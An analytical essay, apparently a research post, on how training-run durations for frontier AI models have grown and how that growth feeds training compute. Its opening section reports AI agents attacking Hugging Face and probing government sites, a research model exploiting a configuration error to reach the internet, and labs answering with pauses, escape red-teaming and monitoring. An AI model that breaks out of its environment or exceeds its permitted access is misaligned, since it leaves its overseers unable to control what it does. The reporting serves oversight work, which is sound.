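In 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training for safety and security reasons. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, which the company used to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI gave no exact dates, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the pause in July.

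OpenAI announced the second pause, which covered its most capable models, around September 25 and resumed training on October 1. The pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Condon reported that the company expects to have to pause again. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had also temporarily stopped some advanced training.

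Pauses can delay a run as much as failures do. A 90-day run that stopped for two weeks would take 104 days. If OpenAI's second pause began when the company announced it, a 90-day run interrupted by both pauses would take about 110 days. OpenAI did not name the affected runs in its August statement, so it is unclear whether both pauses interrupted any single run.

A pause adds to a run's wall-clock duration but not to its accelerator-hours, if the developer uses the chips for other work or doesn't count the idle time. Training for 90 days on 100,000 GPUs uses 216 million GPU-hours, with or without a two-week pause. Dividing that total by the number of GPUs gives 90 days, even if the run took 104 days with the pause. Failures usually add to both measures, because the GPUs stay assigned to the job while it restarts.

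A pause before a run starts delays the model's release but does not count toward the run's duration. In August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

The new safeguards may lengthen runs even without pauses. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as generating the output it checks. Reinforcement learning requires the model to generate a lot of output, so a run that spent most of its compute on generation could take nearly 20% longer on the same number of chips. Staff are also expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert.

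### How much of the long-run rise failures explain

AlexNet trained for five to six days in 2012, and the largest runs of 2023 to 2025 took about 90 days, roughly 16 times as long. If AlexNet lost no time and the recent runs had 90% goodput, the recent runs would have taken 81 days without the lost time, still nearly 15 times as long as AlexNet. Lost time would then explain about 4% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Over 12 years, it would have added less than 1% a year to training time, compared with the 20% annual growth that Epoch AI found for notable models.

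Even if the recent runs had been as inefficient as OPT-175B, lost time would explain only about a fifth of the rise. The effect on the recorded trend is probably even smaller, because some entries in Epoch AI's table, including the one for OPT-175B, appear to leave out stoppages.

Better recovery from failures has probably shortened large runs since 2022. With the same amount of productive training, raising goodput from 55% to 90% would cut the elapsed time by 39%. The 2026 pauses came too late to affect the rise up to early 2025, but they could make later runs look longer in records based on start and end dates.

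## How fast durations grew and how much this added to compute

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI believed that longer training runs had a "quite small" effect on the growth of training compute, because training lengths seemed to be rising linearly in the few cases they had checked. They mentioned this only in a footnote to their report on the longest training run. Epoch AI has since measured the trend on many more models, and it now attributes about a third of the growth in training compute for frontier models released since 2018 to longer runs.

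Typical training durations for the largest language models rose from about one month in 2020 to about three months in early 2025. On the same cluster, that would triple the amount of computation, whether the rise was linear or exponential. A straight line through the recorded durations climbs by about 18 days a year. Because a linear rise adds the same number of days each year, the percentage increase shrinks as runs get longer, from nearly 100% in 2020 to about 20% in 2024.

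The footnote also affected the 2022 model, because Sevilla and colleagues counted any growth in training duration as growth in spending. If duration was growing 1.53x a year, budgets were growing about 1.8x a year instead of 2.8x. The optimal run length when hardware and algorithms improve and budgets grow would then have been 8.4 months instead of 6.5.

### The fitted growth rates

Epoch AI has published three fits, each for a different group of models:

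| Models | Published since | Models in the sample | Growth in duration per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 185 | 1.2x | – |
| Top 10 by training compute at release | 2018 | up to 63 | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x (80%) |
| Language models in the top 5 at release | 2020 | 38 | 1.4x | 1.3x–1.5x (90%) |

*The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024) reports the 1.2x figure. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, reports 1.26x. Both use the same kind of sample and period, so the difference may come from updates to the database. Over 15 years, this small difference roughly doubles the total increase, from 15-fold at 1.2x a year to 32-fold at 1.26x.

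Medians from Epoch AI's table offer a simple check. The 20 models published from 2010 to 2013 had a median training time of 3 days, and the 41 published from 2023 to 2025 had a median of 28. The typical publication dates of the two groups are about 11 years apart, so:

yearly growth = (28 ÷ 3)^(1/11) ≈ 1.22

This falls between the two published figures. A few extreme entries hardly affect a median, so they cannot be the cause of the trend.

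The same table shows that training durations grew much faster for models that handle language than for other models, such as image generators, robot controllers and models of proteins. From 2010 to 2013, both groups had a median of 3 days. By 2023 to 2025, the median was 53 days for language models and 14 days for the others. The median grew about 1.3x a year for language models and 1.15x a year for the others.

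### Why the largest models show faster growth

Part of the difference between 1.2x and the higher rates comes from the starting year. The typical run hardly lengthened before 2018, so a fit that starts in 2010 includes eight nearly flat years. The median duration grew about 1.3x a year between the models of 2013 to 2017 and those of 2023 to 2025.

The rest comes from which models each sample includes. Notable models include many small research projects, some of which still train in hours or days. Google DeepMind's weather model FGN took three days to train in 2025, the same as the median for models published from 2010 to 2013. The frontier samples leave out such projects, and since 2020 they have consisted almost entirely of language models.

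The gap between 1.53x and 1.4x is harder to interpret because the two ranges overlap. The starting year probably explains some of it. In 2018 and 2019, a model could be among the ten largest after a very short run. A translation model from Facebook and Google trained for 1.2 days, Facebook's RoBERTa for 5, and the image classifier Noisy Student for 6. These short runs make the 1.53x line steeper, while the 1.4x fit begins in 2020 and leaves them out. The 1.4x fit also came later, in July 2025, so it could include more of the models released after 2023, when durations may have levelled off.

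Pilz and colleagues report that training duration grew 1.4x a year for the ten largest training runs between 2019 and 2025. They cite the Epoch AI analysis that now reports 1.53x a year, so their figure is not a separate measurement.

### How many models the trend rests on

Epoch AI says that 38 models remained in its language-model sample after it removed those without a duration. However, its published tables list about 40 language models that were among the five largest when they came out, from Google's Meena in January 2020 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and give durations for only 16 of them. An apparently unpublished Epoch AI draft, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, similarly starts from 42 models, of which 19 had estimates of both compute and duration. Epoch AI may therefore have counted the 38 models before removing those without durations.

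A log-linear fit to the 16 models gives growth in training duration of 1.38x a year, with a 90% interval of about 1.24x to 1.54x. This is close to Epoch AI's result, but the interval is wider, as expected with a smaller sample.

With only 16 models, a single entry can affect the growth rate. GPT-3's duration of 15 days is the shortest and one of the earliest, and it has no published derivation. Without it, the growth rate falls to 1.32x. Removing Falcon-180B instead, the longest run at 180 days, lowers the rate to 1.35x. Epoch AI's table lists Grok 3 at 90 days, but EPRI says the run may have taken around 120 days, based on posts by Elon Musk about when the cluster came online and when pretraining ended. Using 120 days would raise the rate to just over 1.40x.

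The growth rate stays above 1.2x under each of these changes. Over the whole period, training durations grew faster for the largest language models than for notable models in general, but the increase ended with GPT-4. A trend line through the durations of the eight models from GPT-4 onward is almost flat.

### Two very long entries

The longest durations in the table are 296 days for OpenAI Five and 272 for DreamerV3, a system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto that learns to play many different games. The DreamerV3 entry looks odd next to its training compute of 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

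(2.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ (272 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 9.4 × 10¹² FLOP per second

That is only about 3% of the peak speed of one A100 GPU. A single chip might have run slowly for nine months, or the 272 days could be the combined time of many shorter runs on different games. The compute and duration alone are not enough to tell which, so the entry is poor evidence that anyone trained a model for nine calendar months.

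Removing DreamerV3 makes almost no difference to the trends. The 2023 to 2025 median stays at 28 days, and the growth rate for notable models would fall by less than half a percentage point. DreamerV3 used far too little compute to enter either frontier sample.

OpenAI Five affects the growth estimate more, because it was among the ten largest models when OpenAI published it. The tables give durations for about 36 top-10 models since 2018, excluding fine-tuned ones. Fitting all of them gives growth of 1.45x a year. Leaving out OpenAI Five raises this to 1.53x, because it was the longest run in the table and came early in the period.

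### Duration's share of compute growth

Training compute is the product of the number of accelerators, the speed of each one, and the time they run. Growth factors multiply in the same way, so there is no direct way to say what percentage of a product comes from each factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which can be divided into shares. Epoch AI did this for the top-10 models since 2018:

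| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | 1.69x | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 0.425 | 33% |
| Peak speed of each accelerator | 1.41x | 0.344 | 27% |
| All three multiplied | 3.65x | 1.294 | 100% (rounded) |

Longer runs therefore contributed more than faster chips but less than larger numbers of chips. If the other factors stayed the same, duration's share would be 27% at the low end of its growth range and 38% at the high end.

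The product of the three rates, 3.65x, is lower than the 4.17x that Epoch AI found when it measured compute growth directly. This is mainly because some models have a known duration but an unknown number of chips, or the reverse, so each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. When Epoch AI used only models for which it had all three numbers, their product grew 4.27x a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct measurement.

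Utilization is a possible fourth factor. It grew about 1.1x a year across the 22 models that had an estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.0x to 1.2x. Including it would bring the product to 4.0x and reduce duration's share to 31%. Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small and the trend was weak.

The result changed little when Epoch AI repeated the calculation with the top 5 and top 15 models and with starting years from 2017 to 2019. In the top 5, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%, leaving less for chip speed and duration. Starting in 2017 raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year. If the other growth rates stayed the same, duration's share would be 30%. Because chip speed rises in steps as new generations arrive, Epoch AI also tested a stepped trend in place of a smooth curve and found a similar growth rate.

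The share is smaller for other groups of models. For notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives compute growth of 4.4x a year, so:

ln 1.2 ÷ ln 4.4 = 0.182 ÷ 1.482 ≈ 12%

The same source also gives a compute growth rate of 4.7x, from a fit to 428 models, but the share of growth due to longer durations is still 12%. With EPRI's figures of 1.26x for duration and 4.6x for compute, the share is 15%.

For the largest language models since 2020, the share lies in between. Among the 16 with known durations, compute grew about 4.4x a year and duration grew 1.38x, so longer runs account for 22% of compute growth. Epoch AI mentions the one-third share alongside its 1.4x growth rate, but the two figures come from different samples. At 1.4x a year, longer runs could account for a third of compute growth only if compute grew about 2.7x a year, and it grew much faster.

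### A comparison with supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues found that the peak speed of the largest company-owned AI supercomputers grew 3.0x a year, counting each chip's fastest number format. Training compute for the largest models grew 4.2x a year. Run durations growing 1.4x a year can account for the difference, since 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2. On these figures, longer runs contributed 23% of the growth in training compute, measured on a log scale.

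The match is less exact than it looks. If duration grew 1.53x, the product would be 4.6x, still inside the 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x for compute growth. The hardware figure also describes the largest clusters that companies owned, which they did not always use for their largest training runs.

Pilz and colleagues also estimated how fast a cluster each training run would have needed, by dividing compute by duration and assuming 40% utilization. The required speed grew 3.4x a year. For models with no known duration, they used the value predicted by a trend line through the others. If those models trained for less time than the line predicts, they needed faster clusters than Pilz and colleagues calculated. Because the 3.4x estimate relies partly on the duration trend, it is not independent evidence for that trend.

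By these estimates, longer training runs account for about a fifth to a third of compute growth at the frontier. The lower end better fits the largest language models since 2020, and the higher end depends on including 2018 and 2019.

### What happens if durations stop growing

Suppose training compute is growing 5x a year, a pace that leading developers may be able to keep up according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. If duration accounts for 1.4x of that and then stops growing while nothing else changes, compute growth falls to:

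5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6x a year

If durations stopped growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take about 22 months instead of 17. After five years, the largest run would use about 580 times the starting compute, instead of about 3,100 times. If duration had been growing 1.53x a year, compute growth would fall further, to 3.3x a year.

Epoch AI's draft estimated the effect of longer training runs on compute growth by calculating how much compute each past model's hardware would have delivered in exactly one year. That amount grew 3.2x a year, compared with 4.8x for the compute the models actually used. The gap overstates the contribution of longer runs, because the 4.8x comes from all 42 models and the 3.2x from only 19. For the 16 models in the published tables, compute grew 4.4x a year with actual durations and 3.2x with durations fixed at one year. The draft's 90% interval for the fixed-duration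 rate was wide, from 2.3x to 4.3x.

Developers might avoid slower growth by building faster clusters or spreading one run over several data centers. To keep compute growing 5x a year with fixed durations, they would have to make the training cluster five times as fast every year. With chips improving 1.41x a year, that means using 3.5 times as many chips each year, up from 2.5 times while durations were growing.

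The world's supply of chips would make it hard to sustain such rapid growth in the speed of training clusters. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at a similar rate, a training cluster that becomes 3.6x as fast each year will use a share of that capacity that grows about 1.4x a year. If the cluster becomes 5x as fast each year, its share will double annually, so a developer that started with 1% of the world's AI computing power would need 32% after five years.

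Larger clusters may also take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each further tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. This estimate applies mainly to a developer's total stock of chips, so a company could still enlarge its biggest training run by moving chips from other work.

Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest company supercomputers were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. The margin for Grok 3 was much smaller. If utilization was 40%, as they assume, its 90-day run needed a cluster with a peak of about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Even after it grew to 200,000 chips, xAI's Colossus was only about two to four times as fast as that, depending on the number format.

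A gradual slowdown is more likely than a sudden stop. Epoch AI expects durations to grow 10 to 20% a year through 2030, down from 26 to 50% in the past, because many runs already exceed 100 days and developers want to release new models quickly. At 15% a year, runs that take 100 days in 2025 would take about 200 days in 2030, which is still below Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit. If durations grew 10 to 20% a year and the rest of the earlier example stayed the same, compute growth would fall from 5x to between 3.9x and 4.3x a year.

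Slower growth in duration also affects electricity demand, since longer runs need less power at any one time. EPRI expressed this as:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

Compute is growing 4x a year, duration 1.26x and efficiency 1.4x, so the power needed for the largest run grows 2.27x a year. If duration stopped growing, power would grow 2.86x a year. EPRI's main forecast is that power will grow 2.6x a year to 2030, faster than the 2.2x observed since 2018, mostly because EPRI expects durations to grow more slowly.

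That forecast assumes that developers make up for shorter runs with larger clusters. EPRI warns that compute and duration are not causally independent, so compute growth might slow instead, and power demand would then rise less than forecast. Likewise, developers might have bought more chips if runs had stayed short, so duration's one-third share of past growth does not mean that compute would have grown a third more slowly.

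### Models with no recorded duration

All of these growth rates depend on which durations become public, and the share that does has been falling. The table below counts the models in two Epoch AI lists, one with estimates of training compute and one with training times:

| Year of publication | Models with training compute | Models with a training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 59 | 30 |
| 2023 | 64 | 28 |
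| 2024 | 54 | 10 |
| 2025 | 22 | 3 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the compute list includes fine-tuned models and the duration list does not. But that was also true in 2022, when the duration list had half as many entries as the compute list. By 2025, it had about a seventh as many.

Secrecy is probably not the only reason, because the published lists also lag behind new releases. As of December 2026, the most recent entry in either list is from September 2025. When developers reveal little, compute is easier to estimate than duration, since analysts can work from a model's size, training data or benchmark scores, but they can't determine from these how many days the chips ran.

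The three durations from 2025 are weak evidence about the trend. FGN took 3 days, Grok 3 took 90 and EXAONE 4.0 took 133. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter language model from the South Korean company LG, used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute, so its long run mostly reflects a slower cluster. GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 are among the 2025 models with a compute estimate but no duration.

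It is unclear whether the missing models make the trend look too high or too low. Developers that publish their training details often have smaller clusters, as with BLOOM and Falcon-180B, and their runs tend to be long. If these developers' share of the sample grew, recorded durations would rise even if no company trained for longer. But the largest companies could have lengthened their runs since 2023 without any sign of it in the data, because their recorded durations come mostly from leaks and outside estimates.

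### What European rules require developers to record

EU regulators may eventually have better data on training time than the public. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to keeping documentation on each model, and they record details such as training time in the code's *Model Documentation Form*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the commitment covers the information that Article 53(1) and Annexes XI and XII of the AI Act require.

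Who can see the answer depends on their role:

| Recipient | Information about training time |
|---|---|
| AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models | The period measured, its length in wall-clock days, and the hardware days for each type of chip |
| National authorities | The period measured and one of four ranges: under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months, or over 6 months |
| Companies that build the model into their own products | Nothing |

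When the AI Office requests this information, for its own work or on behalf of a national authority, it must state the legal basis and purpose. It can request only the items strictly necessary for its task at the time. Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the developer must then supply the most up-to-date version by the deadline in the request.

The record will also take time to build up. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could begin enforcement, including requests for information, on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring into compliance models released before August 2025, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3.

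Even the AI Office may receive figures too rough to show a trend. Because the form requires only one significant figure, a developer could report any duration from 95 to 149 days as 100. If its training runs lengthened from 100 days to 140 in a year, a 1.4x increase, it could report 100 both times.

The ranges for national authorities are even rougher. The six largest runs with known durations from 2023 to early 2025 took between 89 and 104 days, so they fall on both sides of the three-month boundary despite their similar lengths. A 95-day run would be in the range of 3 to 6 months. If durations grew 1.4x a year from there, they would take about two years to reach the next range.

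## Training in several stages since late 2024

Apart from Grok 3, the language models since late 2024 with documented training times took between three weeks and four and a half months to train. If the largest runs had kept lengthening by 1.4x a year from 90 days in mid-2024, they would have reached about 200 days by December 2026. No documented run lasted that long, but none of these models was among the largest of its time, so they cannot show whether the largest runs stopped getting longer.

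The length of a run has also become harder to define. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Developers build this ability largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts its parameters to make successful behavior more likely. A developer can extend this stage, or repeat it on a model that is already public, without pretraining again.

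### The stages of a run

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at an Abu Dhabi university, describes the whole sequence. The largest of the six has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. The team trained it in four stages:

1. Pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens, in two phases with different mixes of data.
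2. Mid-training on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, including long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work. During this stage, the team raised the amount of text the model can process at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.
3. Reinforcement learning on five copies of the model, each in a different area, such as search or science. The team then merged the copies into one model, which took a few minutes.
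4. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the merged model learned from 330 billion tokens of demonstrations chosen to fix its remaining weaknesses.

Other developers use similar stages in a different order. Microsoft AI also put a mid-training stage with extra science, math and code before reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes separate specialists for areas such as math and coding. DeepSeek trained each specialist with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all, a method called distillation. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA describes training more than ten specialists for the model of the same name, in parallel with the main model's own reinforcement learning.

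### Several durations for one model

Post-training for the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days, with 4.7 days for reinforcement learning and 8.6 for fine-tuning. These figures exclude the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran tests or waited for its turn on a shared cluster, so the calendar time from start to finish was longer.

The 4.7-day figure also depends on parallel training. The team trained the five copies at the same time, and the figure counts only the longest path through the stage. Training them one after another could have taken up to 23.5 days on the same hardware.

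The number of tokens in a training stage does not reliably predict how long it takes. Fine-tuning covered about 2% as many tokens as pretraining and mid-training combined, but took more than a week. At the same pace, the earlier stages would have taken about 440 days. Fine-tuning therefore almost certainly used fewer GPUs or processed each token more slowly, perhaps because its texts were much longer.

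Post-training time did not consistently increase with model size either. It was 14.1 days for the 7-billion-parameter model, slightly longer than for the largest one, and 13.2 days for the 3.7-billion-parameter model. The smallest, with 0.9 billion parameters, took 3.6 days. Its reinforcement learning alternated between math and code, and each round started from the result of the one before, so the team could not run the rounds in parallel.

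The choice of starting point can change a duration even more. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 a month later. R1 started from the V3 base model, which took about 55 days to pretrain. Epoch AI's rules exclude the training time of a base model that is already public, so an entry for R1 would cover only the later stages. If DeepSeek had kept V3 private until R1 was ready, the same work would have counted as one run lasting at least 55 days.

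A database that records a run's duration at release would also omit a later extension, such as Olmo 3's extra 21 days of reinforcement learning, or list it as a separate and much shorter run.

A calculation from a model's token count also leaves out work that the developer repeated. While pretraining its largest model, the K2-Horizon team rolled back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times, usually after a sudden jump in the model's error. The longest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, about 1% of the 450,000 in the finished run. At another point, the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a rollback to an older one got training past the problem.

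Instability can also shorten a run. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra became unstable after about 8 trillion tokens and again after about 16 trillion. The second time, NVIDIA went back to a checkpoint at about 15 trillion, repeating roughly a trillion tokens. NVIDIA did not find the cause, but training stayed stable if the learning rate began to fall immediately. NVIDIA tested schedules ending at 20 and 25 trillion tokens and chose the shorter one, which at a constant speed made pretraining a fifth shorter than the 25-trillion-token schedule.

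### Why longer tasks can slow reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text exists before the run starts, so the chips can process many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own training data by attempting tasks, and it writes each attempt one token at a time. The software then scores the attempts, updates the parameters and starts another round. If every attempt has to finish before the update, then:

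duration ≈ number of rounds × (time for the longest attempt + scoring + update)

Suppose a model generates 50 tokens a second and training takes 500 rounds. If the longest attempt in each round is 20,000 tokens, it takes about 7 minutes, and generation alone adds up to 2.3 days. If the longest attempt is 200,000 tokens, it takes 67 minutes, and the total rises to 23 days. More chips let the model make more attempts at once but do much less to speed up each one.

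Tasks that use outside tools add waiting time, because an agent may have to run a program, load a web page or query a search engine before it can continue. To fine-tune Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA worked with suppliers to collect problems that take 50 to 100 searches each. At ten seconds a search, one attempt would include about 8 to 17 minutes of waiting.

Developers can avoid some of this delay by updating the model with finished attempts while the longer ones continue, though some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. They can also limit the length of attempts or run fewer rounds. Longer tasks are therefore likely to lengthen runs only if developers keep the number of rounds about the same.

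Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently than pretraining, so the same amount of computation takes longer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they gave 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range, the same computation would take about 2.3 times as long in reinforcement learning as in pretraining with the main text's figures, and about seven times as long with the appendix's. These assumptions are inputs to a cost estimate for two Chinese companies and may not apply to the largest developers.

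The published reinforcement learning runs are still short. K2-Horizon's took 4.7 days and Olmo 3's took 21, both less than a typical frontier pretraining run. The case for longer reinforcement learning therefore rests mainly on how the method works. The stage could matter more at companies that train on longer tasks and spend more on it.

### Documented pretraining runs

The table below compares four runs with the 1.4x trend. The last column gives the duration expected at each publication date if the largest runs took 90 days in mid-2024 and kept lengthening by 1.4x a year. The figures for Yi-Lightning and EXAONE 4.0 come from Epoch AI and may include post-training.

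| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Average speed (quadrillion FLOP per second) | Days on the 1.4x line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Lightning | 01.AI | Oct 2024 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 30 | 580 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 55 | 690 | 106 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | LG | Jul 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | 230 | 128 |
| MAI-Base-2 | Microsoft | Oct 2026 | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 38 | 7,300 | 194 |

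DeepSeek-V3's duration is easy to check. DeepSeek reported that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

3.7 × 14.8 ≈ 55 days

The company's total for all stages supports this. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research assistants, quotes it as 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 GPUs. The later stages therefore used only as much GPU time as the whole cluster provides in two days, although they could have lasted longer on fewer GPUs.

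The estimated compute is also consistent with a 55-day run. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finishing in 55 days would require the GPUs to average 34% of their 16-bit peak, which is within the usual range.

EXAONE 4.0 is the only model in the table that falls above the trend line. It took 2.4 times as long to train as DeepSeek-V3 with slightly less compute, probably because its cluster was slower. The cluster's average speed was equivalent to about 600 H100s at 40% utilization.

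The pretraining sections of *DeepSeek-V4* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which cover larger models, give the number of tokens and active parameters but no duration. By the rule of six, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the average speed of DeepSeek-V3's cluster, that would have taken about 160 days. On a cluster three times as fast, it would have taken about as long as DeepSeek-V3.

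DeepSeek reported that when the model's error jumped, the training software briefly switched to a more stable method that made each step take about 20% longer. It switched back once the problem had passed, so the effect on the length of the whole run was negligible.

Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule, but its duration is harder to estimate. NVIDIA did much of the arithmetic in a 4-bit format, which has a higher peak speed than the usual 16-bit one, and kept some parts of the model in more precise formats. Estimating the duration would require the number of chips and the speed they reached with this mix of formats.

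Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Each token therefore takes about twice as much computation as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training Kimi K3 on the same number of tokens and the same cluster as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about twice as long, but the parameter count alone is not enough to calculate how long training took.

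### MAI-Base-2: 38 days on 16,000 GPUs

Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 in August and September 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, the run took 38 days on 16,000 GB200 GPUs. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them for each token.

The hardware gives a rough estimate of the compute. If the GPUs averaged 18.5% of their 16-bit peak, as they did in the main pretraining phase of MAI-Base-1, then:

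16,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.185 × (38 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

By the rule of six, that is enough to train the model on about 50 trillion tokens. The true figure could be higher, because Microsoft raised the utilization of the layers that contain most of the model's parameters from 24% to 35%. If the whole run had been at 35%, it would have used 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

By the lower estimate, MAI-Base-2 used slightly more compute than GPT-4, which trained for 95 days. Microsoft trained it in less than half that time because its cluster was almost three times as fast on average.

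Microsoft reports that MAI-Base-2's training was between 6.3 and 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1's. On those figures, the new cluster could have trained a model as good as MAI-Base-1 in one to two days. Microsoft instead used part of the gain to train a larger model, so the better algorithms did not shorten the run.

Training MAI-Base-2 took 38 days, 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as the 21 to 24 days for MAI-Base-1, on nearly twice as many GPUs. Such comparisons between runs by the same developer are rare, but two runs a few months apart are too few to give a yearly growth rate.

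### Have recent runs fallen below the trend?

The trend line of 1.4x growth per year reaches about 200 days by December 2026, still below the 8.6-month limit from the 2022 model. MAI-Base-2's 38 days is about a fifth of that 200-day figure. Even growth of 10 to 20% a year, which Epoch AI expects through 2030, would have raised the typical duration from 90 days to between 113 and 140.

MAI-Base-2 was probably not one of the largest models of its time. If it had been, the comparison would count against the trend. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run and estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. MAI-Base-2 used about a twentieth as much compute by the lower estimate. Even at their full 16-bit peak for all 38 days, its GPUs would have performed only 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of Grok 4's total.

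At MAI-Base-2's average speed, a run of Grok 4's size would have taken more than two years. Microsoft's short run is therefore weak evidence of how long a developer would spend on a run 20 times as large. But Microsoft, with 16,000 modern GPUs, chose to stop after 38 days, although more weeks on the same cluster would have allowed a larger model or more training data.

The other runs in the table are even less representative of the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. The 1.4x fit covers only language models that were among the five largest at release, so DeepSeek-V3's short run and EXAONE 4.0's long one are not fair tests of it.

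### The largest runs

Epoch AI's table has no training time for any OpenAI model after GPT-4, any Google language model after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, any xAI model after Grok 3, or any Anthropic model. The missing models include nearly all those needed to tell whether frontier runs are still getting longer.

A run's duration cannbe calculated from an estimate of its training compute without details of the cluster. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would have needed 146 days to perform Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while 200,000 would have needed 73. xAI had clusters of both sizes within the year before the release. The run could have taken longer if much of the computation was reinforcement learning at a lower utilization, and the new work could have taken less time if xAI started from a model it had already trained.

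A comment from Microsoft is similarly loose evidence about OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI business, told employees that MAI-Base-2 used a quarter of the compute of the OpenAI model behind GPT-5.6, according to *微软AI负责人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Business Insider. Taken literally, that means the OpenAI model used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Training it would have taken about 150 days at the average speed of Microsoft's cluster, or 38 days on a cluster four times as fast.

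The comment may not refer to total compute. Suleyman also said that MAI-Base-2 needs a twelfth of the compute of an unnamed DeepSeek model. Microsoft's published comparison is with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which by the rule of six took less compute than MAI-Base-2. If Suleyman meant that model, the factor of twelve must describe the compute needed for equal performance. If the comparison with OpenAI works the same way, we can't infer the size of OpenAI's run from it.

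Data centers are now large enough to complete very big training runs quickly. The largest one that Epoch AI knows of is Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, it could perform the computation used to train Grok 4 in three weeks.

But developers could also use such a site for a much larger run. If the largest run had grown 5x a year since Grok 4, it would reach about 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The New Carlisle site would need about 200 days for that, which coincidentally matches the duration on the 1.4x line. A developer could finish sooner by combining several sites or using faster number formats, while pauses like OpenAI's in 2026 would make the run longer. Still, a 200-day run would not be surprising if compute had kept growing 5x a year.

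### Why gaps between releases do not measure training time

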